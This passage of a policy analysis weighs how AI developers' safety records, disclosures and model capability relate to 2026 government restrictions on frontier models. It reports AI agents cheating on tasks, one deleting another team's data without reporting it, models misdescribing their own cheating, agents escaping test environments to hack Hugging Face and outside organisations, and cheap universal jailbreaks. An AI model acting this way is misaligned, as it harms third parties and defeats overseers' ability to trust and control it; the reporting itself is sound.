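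## How safety documentation could lower or raise the risk of intervention

In the June settlement, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. The assumption behind both promises is that a government is less likely to restrict a model it knows well. That is plausible, but reporting a problem also draws officials' attention to it, and a company that calls its own technology dangerous will struggle to argue against restrictions based on that danger. Finding out which effect is stronger requires knowing which developers have the better safety records, and outside rankings of those records measure quite different things.

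### How outsiders rank developers on safety

The broadest ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered public documents, news reports and survey answers about nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it looks for and how it will respond if it finds them. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0.

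Even the highest scorer, Anthropic, earned only a C+, with 2.66. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got 1.32, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C fits the other grades better, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

Companies supply much of the evidence used to grade them. The institute cannot verify what they publish, and it admits it has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little.

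*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a Stanford University team, avoids that problem by measuring disclosure alone. It scores thirteen companies out of 100 on what they reveal about topics such as training data, risks and the steps they take to reduce those risks. A company could therefore score well by fully describing bad practices. IBM scored highest, with 95, while the average fell to 40 from 58 in the previous edition. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Neither shares any information about its training data, the risks of its models or its efforts to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The team suspects that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

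A company's cooperation may also affect its score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to compile the reports on Anthropic and xAI. Those reports also covered models that were old by the time of the June order, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3.

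The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests how models behave, on 1 December 2026. It runs models through 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That benchmark's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Testers have to watch what agents do because asking them is unreliable. In experiments by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, models that had tried to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time.

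OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, gives figures for Anthropic's models and the two worst performers, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Gray Swan, cheating rate |
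|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Middle group | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Middle group | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | C (2.01) | Middle group | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 14 out of 100 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

All three rankings put xAI at or near the bottom, but they disagree about the top. Anthropic leads on overall safety practice, sits far behind IBM on transparency and trails four OpenAI models on cheating. Google's two results differ more than those of most pairs of companies, so a single grade for Google is a poor guide to how any one of its models will behave. OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate, but in July its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This was the year's best-known example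 of cheating. Gray Swan tested newer models, so its result doesn't contradict the July incident, but a regulator who remembers that incident may give little weight to December's 0.8% cheating rate.

In June, officials were arguing about the strength of safeguards, which none of these three columns measures. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak. FAR.AI published these results four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, so they describe a somewhat better-protected model than the one Amazon tested.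 Even so, officials had limited the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, so they were evidently not targeting the developers with the weakest safeguards. Their choice may still have been sensible, because weak safeguards matter less on a model with fewer dangerous capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's grade is also hard to use for predicting interventions because it combines practices that may affect officials in opposite ways. A company earns credit when it lets outsiders test its models before release, when its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, when it reports serious incidents to governments, and when it handles past incidents well. If testing reassures officials and warnings alarm them, a company that does more of both could improve its grade without changing its risk of intervention. A researcher comparing grades with interventions could then find no relationship,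 even if officials reacted strongly to each practice. It therefore makes more sense to consider the possible effects separately.

### Reassurance

A developer can make officials less likely to be surprised by giving government testers a model before its release. The testers find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and officials can ask for changes while the launch can still be delayed. If someone reports a flaw later, officials already know roughly what the model could do without its safeguards, and they know whom to call. Officials without that background have to guess how bad the flaw is, and if they have to decide quickly, they will probably overestimate it.

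The June order fits this theory poorly. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5, and Anthropic had given notice of the launch, but this did not prevent a shutdown three days after release. The institute rated OpenAI highest for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and varied outside testers, but OpenAI still had to stage the release of GPT-5.6. Within weeks of the institute's 3 June cutoff for evidence, officials had limited releases by the two companies at the top of its ranking.

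Safety documentation may reassure officials more reliably about a model's capabilities than about its safeguards. If three teams measure how well a model writes exploits and get similar results, a fourth is unlikely to get a very different one. But a safeguard can survive thousands of hours of testing and then fail against one phrasing that nobody had tried. An official who has heard for months how strong the safeguards are may react worse to such a failure than one who never believed the claims, because the failure also casts doubt on everything else the company said.

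Who did the testing probably matters as well. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that several pay their outside testers. They also noted that OpenAI finished its external testing only after a period of broad internal use. An official has good reason to discount a favourable report that the developer paid for. A report from the government's own laboratory should count for more, but only if the laboratory's staff take part in their superiors' decision, and there is no sign that they did on 12 June.

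Sharing tests may still be useful, because when it reassures the government, no intervention follows and the success goes unreported. The NSA reportedly wanted emergency controls on Anthropic even before the launch, and the earlier reviews may have delayed them.

### Alarm

The opposite theory is that a developer's own warnings give governments grounds to restrict it. The Financial Times headlined a piece "How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban". *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar argument through a timeline. In January Dario Amodei published a 19,000-word essay that called AI a "serious civilisational challenge". Over the following months Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public, called for a coordinated industry-wide slowdown, and then released the model anyway. Stan judges that no other company has had its warnings "turned against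 it quite so brutally".

A developer's published warnings could help officials justify an order. Officials would normally have to assemble evidence of what an item can do to show the unacceptable risk that Commerce cited in June. For Mythos, Anthropic had already published that evidence. The Future of Life Institute relies on a 2026 paper by Carlini and colleagues for the claims that Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and that it wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Officials could cite those findings in their justification, and Anthropic would then have to argue that they were exaggerating the importance of its own results.

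Officials cited Amodei's nuclear-bomb comparison when they explained the order, which is some direct evidence that they had noticed the warnings. But they spoke anonymously and after the decision, so they had good reason to choose the explanation that blamed his own words.

Several facts count against the theory. The government did not depend on Anthropic for its knowledge of Mythos, because the NSA had seen the model find weaknesses in classified systems. The warnings had also gone on for months before the government acted, and the letter came one day after Amazon's chief executive passed on his researchers' finding. The warnings can help explain why officials were receptive, but not why they acted on that Friday.

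The theory that warnings invite intervention is harder to reconcile with the treatment of other developers. The institute records that OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of Anthropic doing so, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Only Anthropic received an export-control letter. The theory could still hold if general warnings about the future are harmless and a company gets into trouble by warning about a particular product it is about to sell. That distinction is reasonable, but the company with the most alarming product also has the most to warn about, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning or the product itself prompted the letter.

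Some officials draw a different conclusion from the warnings. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has said that AI companies are trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). An official who believes this sees the warnings as manipulation rather than as evidence that the models are especially dangerous, and may well want to investigate the companies. A warning can therefore raise the risk of intervention whether or not the official believes it.

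The contradiction between the warnings and the release is a more convincing explanation than the warnings themselves. Amodei's nuclear comparison would have done little harm if he had agreed to switch the model off for the weekend, and his refusal to do so at once would have looked less strange if he had always described AI as ordinary software. Anthropic had also weakened its earlier pledge to pause if its models became too dangerous, a change the institute's reviewers sharply criticised. A company that warns of catastrophe, loosens its promises and ships the product may look insincere or reckless to an official, and neither impression helps the company when that official calls.

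Anthropic would probably still have received the letter if it had issued fewer warnings, because neither Amazon's finding nor the dispute over Project Glasswing depended on them. Silence would also have carried a risk, since officials who discovered the same abilities on their own could have asked why nobody had told them.

### Discovery

When a company discloses an incident, a regulator learns when it happened and who was harmed. The regulator can then ask for documents, check them against a legal duty, and open a formal investigation if the answers are poor. Two sets of events from the second half of 2026 seem to follow this path.

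In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

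On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But it exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it applies because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

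So far the Commission has only requested information, which restricts nobody, and has not opened a formal investigation. It is unclear how far the disclosures prompted the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, without naming any. The requests covered three topics, including whether developers test models in environments that the models cannot escape. The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August and would presumably have written to the leading developers that autumn anyway. The disclosures gave it better questions to ask, and they may still lead to formal proceedings against two of the recipients.

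The American case is a less clear example than it first appeared. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The demands asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, according to a person familiar with them cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). Walker reports that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If so, the disclosure cannot have started the investigation, though it probably led to some of the requests.

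The FTC, which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, also asked for marketing materials. Safety documentation can therefore also hurt its publisher by exposing it to accusations of deception. A company that publishes a 200-page system card is easier to accuse than one that says nothing about safety, because someone may later test its many statements against its internal records. Careful companies can manage this risk by publishing only what they can support, but their lawyers may prefer that they publish less.

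Companies still have good reason not to hide their incidents, because others may expose them, and the trouble that follows exposure usually looks worse than the trouble that follows disclosure. Hugging Face had its own reasons to find out who had broken into its systems, as most victims would. Journalists also uncover incidents. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of which the public had not heard about. Two days later, Florida's attorney general cited that report when he asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI.

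Companies may also be losing the choice of whether to report incidents. Curi writes that in October the administration's new AI task force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all companies must report incidents and fix them immediately. Once everyone has to report, officials can no longer treat a report as a sign of unusual honesty, and a company that stays quiet has to answer for failing to report as well as for the incident itself.

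### What environmental regulators did with self-reports

Environmental regulators have far more experience with companies that report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such companies leniency since the 1990s. Under its 2000 policy, a company can avoid the entire part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence if it finds the violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it, normally within 60. A company that meets every condition except systematic checks gets 75% off that part of the fine.

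Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied what happened to such companies afterwards by comparing facilities that had reported their own violations with similar facilities that had not, before and after the reports. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose inspectors used to visit both kinds of facility once a year, and later visited the self-reporters 0.6 times a year and the others 0.9 times. Visits to the self-reporters fell by 0.4, but visits to the others also fell by 0.1, presumably for reasons unrelated to reporting, so the effect of reporting would be the remaining 0.3.

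In the real data, regulators did shift enforcement away from companies that reported their own violations. They seem to have treated self-reporting as a sign that a company was policing itself. They also seem to have been right, because the facilities that reported violations and committed to self-policing went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. These findings are the opposite of what the discovery theory predicts, and they are better evidence than a few news stories about two AI companies.

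There are good reasons to doubt that the EPA evidence applies to frontier AI. The EPA oversees far more facilities than it can visit, so knowing which ones to skip saves its inspectors time. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an official gains almost nothing by ignoring one. The EPA had also published its terms for leniency in advance, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents without a comparable promise from the European Commission or the FTC. Finally, many environmental violations are routine, such as a missing form, while an AI agent hacking a stranger's servers during a test is unfamiliar and dramatic.

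The outcomes differ too. Toffel and Short measured how often inspectors visited, and inspections recur. They did not study whether a regulator would shut down a factory on the day it heard about a dangerous fault, which is much closer to what happened in June. Their result suggests that officials who deal with many companies under settled rules can learn to treat candour as a good sign, but an official with no such rules and one frightening report may not.

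### Responsiveness

A company's response to a reported flaw may matter more than anything it published beforehand. The report gives officials a specific problem to follow, so they can see whether the company fixes the flaw, switches the product off or disputes the report, and how long it takes. They can't learn this from a safety policy, because every safety policy promises a good response.

Several of the cases fit this pattern. In June officials said that a pause would have avoided the order, and Trump became friendlier once he thought Amodei was responding quickly. The AI Office began with voluntary documents and moved to formal requests because it found the documents inadequate. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC, but this is weak evidence because any company would say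 that.

A larger concession did not obviously help either. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done poorly in safety tests. Officials had wanted something close to this from Anthropic. Two days later the FTC confirmed its investigation, and two weeks after that it sent the subpoenas. The agency was asking about past conduct and consumer protection, which cancelling one model does not settle. A company that responds to one problem seems to earn goodwill mainly on that problem.

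Hindsight can also distort judgments of responsiveness. An official who has just restricted a product is likely to describe its maker as uncooperative, while a company that quietly fixes a flaw after a phone call may get no news coverage. To use responsiveness for prediction, someone would have to record how a company responded before learning what the government did. The Future of Life Institute has started to do this with a new indicator of how companies handle serious incidents. Its reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud, for example, with properly addressing an incident in which an agent had acted without permission. Such scores will be more useful once they cover enough incidents that led to no official action.

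### Grok's sexualised images

In the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, government action followed a weak safety record. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to put them in underwear or bikinis. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation to paying subscribers, but many officials were not satisfied. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission did so on 26 January.

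None of these officials needed a system card or a company disclosure, because users were posting the images in public. The case suggests a simpler link between safety and intervention than the other theories. A developer with poor safeguards is more likely to cause visible harm, and governments respond to visible harm. On this account, good documentation matters only insofar as it reflects good safeguards.

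X's later conduct did affect how the episode ended. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. Fable 5 likewise returned after Anthropic added a classifier that satisfied the government. The two companies had very different safety records at the outset, so officials' acceptance of the new safeguards seems to have mattered more for restoring access than those records did.

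It is less clear that anyone could have predicted the trouble from xAI's scores. The company failed the Future of Life Institute's July assessment, but the reviewers had the Grok images available when they graded it, so the grade partly reflects the scandal. Only scores from before January can show whether the trouble was predictable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and the institute's own table together show that xAI had a D in the previous edition and ranked fourth of eight. Someone relying on that ranking would have worried about Meta and DeepSeek first. The transparency index of December 2025 was a better predictor, with xAI tied for last place. However, it was tied with Midjourney, an image-generation company that none of these actions targeted.

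## Whether capability explains which models are restricted

In June 2026 officials limited releases by the two developers with the highest safety grades. Those developers also had the models that were best at finding and exploiting software flaws, so capability looks like a simpler predictor of restriction than safety record. The consequences for every other developer depend heavily on whether officials restrict only the strongest model (the rank hypothesis) or all models above some capability level (the threshold hypothesis).

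### What happens when a rival catches up

The two hypotheses predict the same thing while only one model is above the threshold, which was roughly the situation when Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Their predictions differ once a rival's model also crosses it.

Suppose developer A's model scores 80 on a test of hacking ability, developer B's scores 70, and officials restrict A's. B then releases a model that scores 85. If officials care about rank, they restrict B's new model and have little reason to keep restricting A's. If they have a threshold of 75, they restrict both, and the number of restricted models keeps growing until they raise or drop the threshold. If B's new model had scored 79 instead, it would have ranked second and avoided restriction under the rank hypothesis, but it would still have crossed the threshold.

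The day after the June order, an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, which wanted to be sure its own national security systems were hardened enough. This describes something like a threshold, which depends on the government's defences as well as on the model. An official told Curi that the hardening could happen within weeks, after which the same model would presumably need less restraint.

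Another official gave a reason that had little to do with capability. This official told The Information, in remarks relayed by Digital Today, that the directive was specific to Anthropic's response to the government's concerns and that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other AI companies. Both officials spoke anonymously. They could both be right, because the government may use capability to choose which models to examine and then consider the developer's conduct when deciding how to respond to a problem.

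### GPT-5.5 and the bar Mythos set

OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which it performed about as well as Mythos. This result makes the official's statement about the bar hard to accept as it stands.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a suite of 95 hacking puzzles at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, the average success rate was 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. The gap between the top two was within the margin of error, so luck could easily have produced it. Even if half of the 95 puzzles were expert ones, 2.8 percentage points would equal little more than one puzzle.

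The institute also ran both models against a simulated company network. Getting through it requires 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. That difference is almost no evidence that Mythos is better. If both models had the same 25% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals after ten would still differ by at least one about 79% of the time.

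Nobody was defending the simulated network, and nothing happened when a model did something that would have set off alarms at a real company. The results therefore show that both models could break into a poorly protected network, but not whether either could break into a well-protected one, which is closer to what officials worried about when they talked of hardening national security systems.

The institute tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, not Mythos 5, which Commerce restricted in June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as slightly more capable. GPT-5.5 could therefore have matched Mythos Preview but fallen short of Mythos 5, so the statement may be true if the official meant Mythos 5.

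But officials had been uneasy about Mythos since the spring, well before Mythos 5 existed as a product. Around the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites an anonymous official quoted by Bloomberg. The administration was concerned about computing capacity as well as security. In the same weeks OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign allies sign up for versions of its models with looser cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Officials were already treating two models of similar measured ability quite differently.

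Safeguards could explain some of that. OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and kept the looser versions for vetted defenders, so an ordinary user may not have had the full ability that the institute measured. However, the institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

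On paper this was a worse failure than the one Amazon reported in June, because Amazon's method unlocked only one kind of task, yet no American order followed. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, calls the decision to leave GPT-5.5 alone the biggest hypocrisy in the government's position. He argues that the export control order did little for security because people could get the same broad ability from OpenAI. He is right that the published tests do not justify treating the models differently. Other possible justifications are that OpenAI updated its model quickly, or that the institute reported its jailbreak before the administration had an executive order on the subject. But these concern conduct and timing, and neither would exempt a model from a capability threshold.

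### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was a test of whether officials would apply the same standard to companies other than Anthropic. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June he spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House's cybersecurity and science-policy offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of partners.

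In a memo to staff the same day, Thursday 25 June, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on Friday 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

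Accounts of how officials approved customers differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* says the government handpicked the customers, whereas OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names and the government gave feedback. Officials do less in OpenAI's version, but they can keep a customer out in both.

OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a broad release, but it also objected to them. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's post named after the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, says this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps good tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The post also gives OpenAI's own reason for going slowly, which is that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI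 might therefore have staged some of the release without a government request. The government's clearest contribution was approving individual customers.

Officials gave capability as the reason. A source familiar with the situation told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". OpenAI's own results roughly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack unaided. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the top level of cyber danger in the company's safety policy.

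Curi reports that over the next two weeks CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the office's questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

This sequence counts against the rank hypothesis. Roytburg and Nolan write that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5, so officials were probably restricting the second most capable model. The evidence also counts against the hypothesis if only models on the market are ranked. Anthropic's models were offline that week, so GPT-5.6 would have been the strongest on the market. But GPT-5.5 had a good claim to be the strongest from the night of 12 June, and officials left it on sale.

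The threshold hypothesis fits the evidence only if the threshold lies above GPT-5.5, which officials never restricted, and no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which they did restrict. That range is narrow, and published tests put both models close to Mythos Preview. Government testers may well have seen a real difference that the public could not. It is also possible that "Mythos-like" had no exact meaning and that officials became more cautious after June.

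### Why a request and an order are different outcomes

This case is the most useful comparison with the June order because the circumstances were so similar. The same administration dealt with both companies within two weeks, under the same unfinished executive order. Lutnick was involved in both cases, and officials cited the risk of cyberattacks in each. The models were also close in ability. The main differences were the developer, its dealings with officials, and whether officials intervened before or after the launch.

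The government treated OpenAI much more mildly. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, whereas Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it ignored the letter. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a product they had never used, while Anthropic's customers lost one that some had already built into their businesses. OpenAI had weeks of discussion with officials, and Anthropic says it had 90 minutes. However, a company can challenge an order in court, at least on narrow grounds, but a judge cannot strike down a request.

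The request was still less voluntary than it sounds. Tom's Hardware cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". A White House official disputed such descriptions, telling Curi that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official's statement is correct about the law but poorly describes what happened during that fortnight, when the government reviewed OpenAI's customers one at a time.

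The June order probably gave the request much of its force. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after Anthropic's models went offline. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described the result to Fortune as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". If OpenAI complied partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic, the two cases are not independent, and OpenAI's easier treatment is weaker evidence of how officials would have handled the same refusal from a company they liked better.

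Longer Ramblings' *Fables*, a blog post from early July, argues that the GPT-5.6 request rules out the idea that officials saw Fable as a "singular menace" or acted purely out of spite. That seems right, but the post also concedes that an export-control directive was far more heavy-handed than the arrangement with OpenAI, so some particular hostility to Anthropic is still possible. Capability predicted both interventions if every limit on deployment counts as a restriction, but if only binding orders count, two models of similar ability were treated very differently for some reason other than capability.

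### Stronger models in the autumn

OpenAI began releasing its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It was the company's first to reach the Critical level, so by OpenAI's own measure it was more dangerous than any model officials had dealt with in June. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, as Axios explains in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Both hypotheses predict a restriction at least as tight as the one on GPT-5.6.

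The known limits on Astra were looser. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing once it saw that the model might be Critical. It then released Astra to a limited set of organisations, promised access to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. It is unclear whether officials tested Astra beforehand or asked for any of these limits. If they did, the process caused much less public friction than in June. Otherwise, OpenAI alone decided to release a model that exceeded any capability threshold officials could plausibly have set in June.

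Astra also shows that the rank hypothesis depends heavily on the choice of ranking. OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). But on a broad index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2026), Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also beat Astra. An official worried about the top general-purpose model would have focused on Anthropic that week, while one worried about hacking would probably have focused on OpenAI. Anyone testing the rank hypothesis has to choose the ranking first, or nearly every intervention will appear to have targeted a "leading" model.

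Officials can also restrict only the models they know about. Longer Ramblings points out that staged releases show the government the models a company plans to sell, and may encourage companies to keep their most powerful systems in-house. Later in September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet" the company's own bar, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This was not a government intervention, although the result for users was the same as if a government had blocked the model.

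GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 were all public by December. Two of them are direct successors to models that officials restricted in June, and a fixed capability threshold should have restricted them too. It is unclear what review each model went through. The 12 June letter to Anthropic remains the only known export-control order against a particular frontier model, although such letters are confidential and a developer that agrees to a private request has little reason to announce it.

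### An open model from China

The US government could not have restricted Kimi K3 in the same way. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint assessment of the release that the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published on 23 July.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It did not achieve the most serious kind of success, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20. It completed a 32-step simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary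 customers would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

Kimi K3 trailed the April models by a smaller margin, reaching step 17 on average compared with about step 22. Mythos Preview had finished three times in ten attempts and GPT-5.5 twice, on what appears to be the same network. If the bar was Mythos Preview, Kimi K3, an open model, was approaching it three months after Anthropic had judged that level of ability too dangerous for general release.

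Kimi K3 fits both hypotheses because it was neither the most capable model nor capable enough to reach the threshold. Its successors may not fit both. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can copy them, and an American export control cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing. Washington could press American firms not to host such a model, but it could not take the model offline as it did Fable 5. A threshold that formally covers all models would then mainly restrict American developers that don't publish their weights. Officials' ability to restrict a model may predict intervention as well as the model's capability does.

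### The September accord and the cryptography request

Two later developments did not restrict any released model. On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments apply to companies regardless of what their latest models can do, and Nvidia is better known for chips than for models. The accord is therefore little evidence about the role of capability rank or thresholds. It could still make emergency orders rarer if officials come to trust the auditors.

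In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

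A capability threshold explains the request better than capability rank does, since the agency approached two companies at once over a specific ability. The discovery theory explains it at least as well, because officials had learned of the weaknesses from the companies themselves. Officials might not have contacted a developer that had equally capable models but kept quiet. The request also shows that officials can be concerned about work inside the laboratory before a model is released, where public rankings of released models are of little use.

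### How the hypotheses fit the sequence

| Model | Evidence of cyber ability | Known government action | Rank hypothesis | Threshold hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | Level with Mythos Preview in UK tests | None | Fits if Mythos led | Fits only if the bar was higher than Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Probably the highest at the time | Export-control order | Fits | Fits |
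| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Close to Mythos Preview, slightly behind Mythos 5 | Request for a limited preview | Does not fit | Fits if "Mythos-like" is enough |
| Kimi K3, July | Well behind the best closed models | Joint British and American testing | Fits | Fits |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's first model at its Critical level | Unclear | Doubtful | Doubtful |

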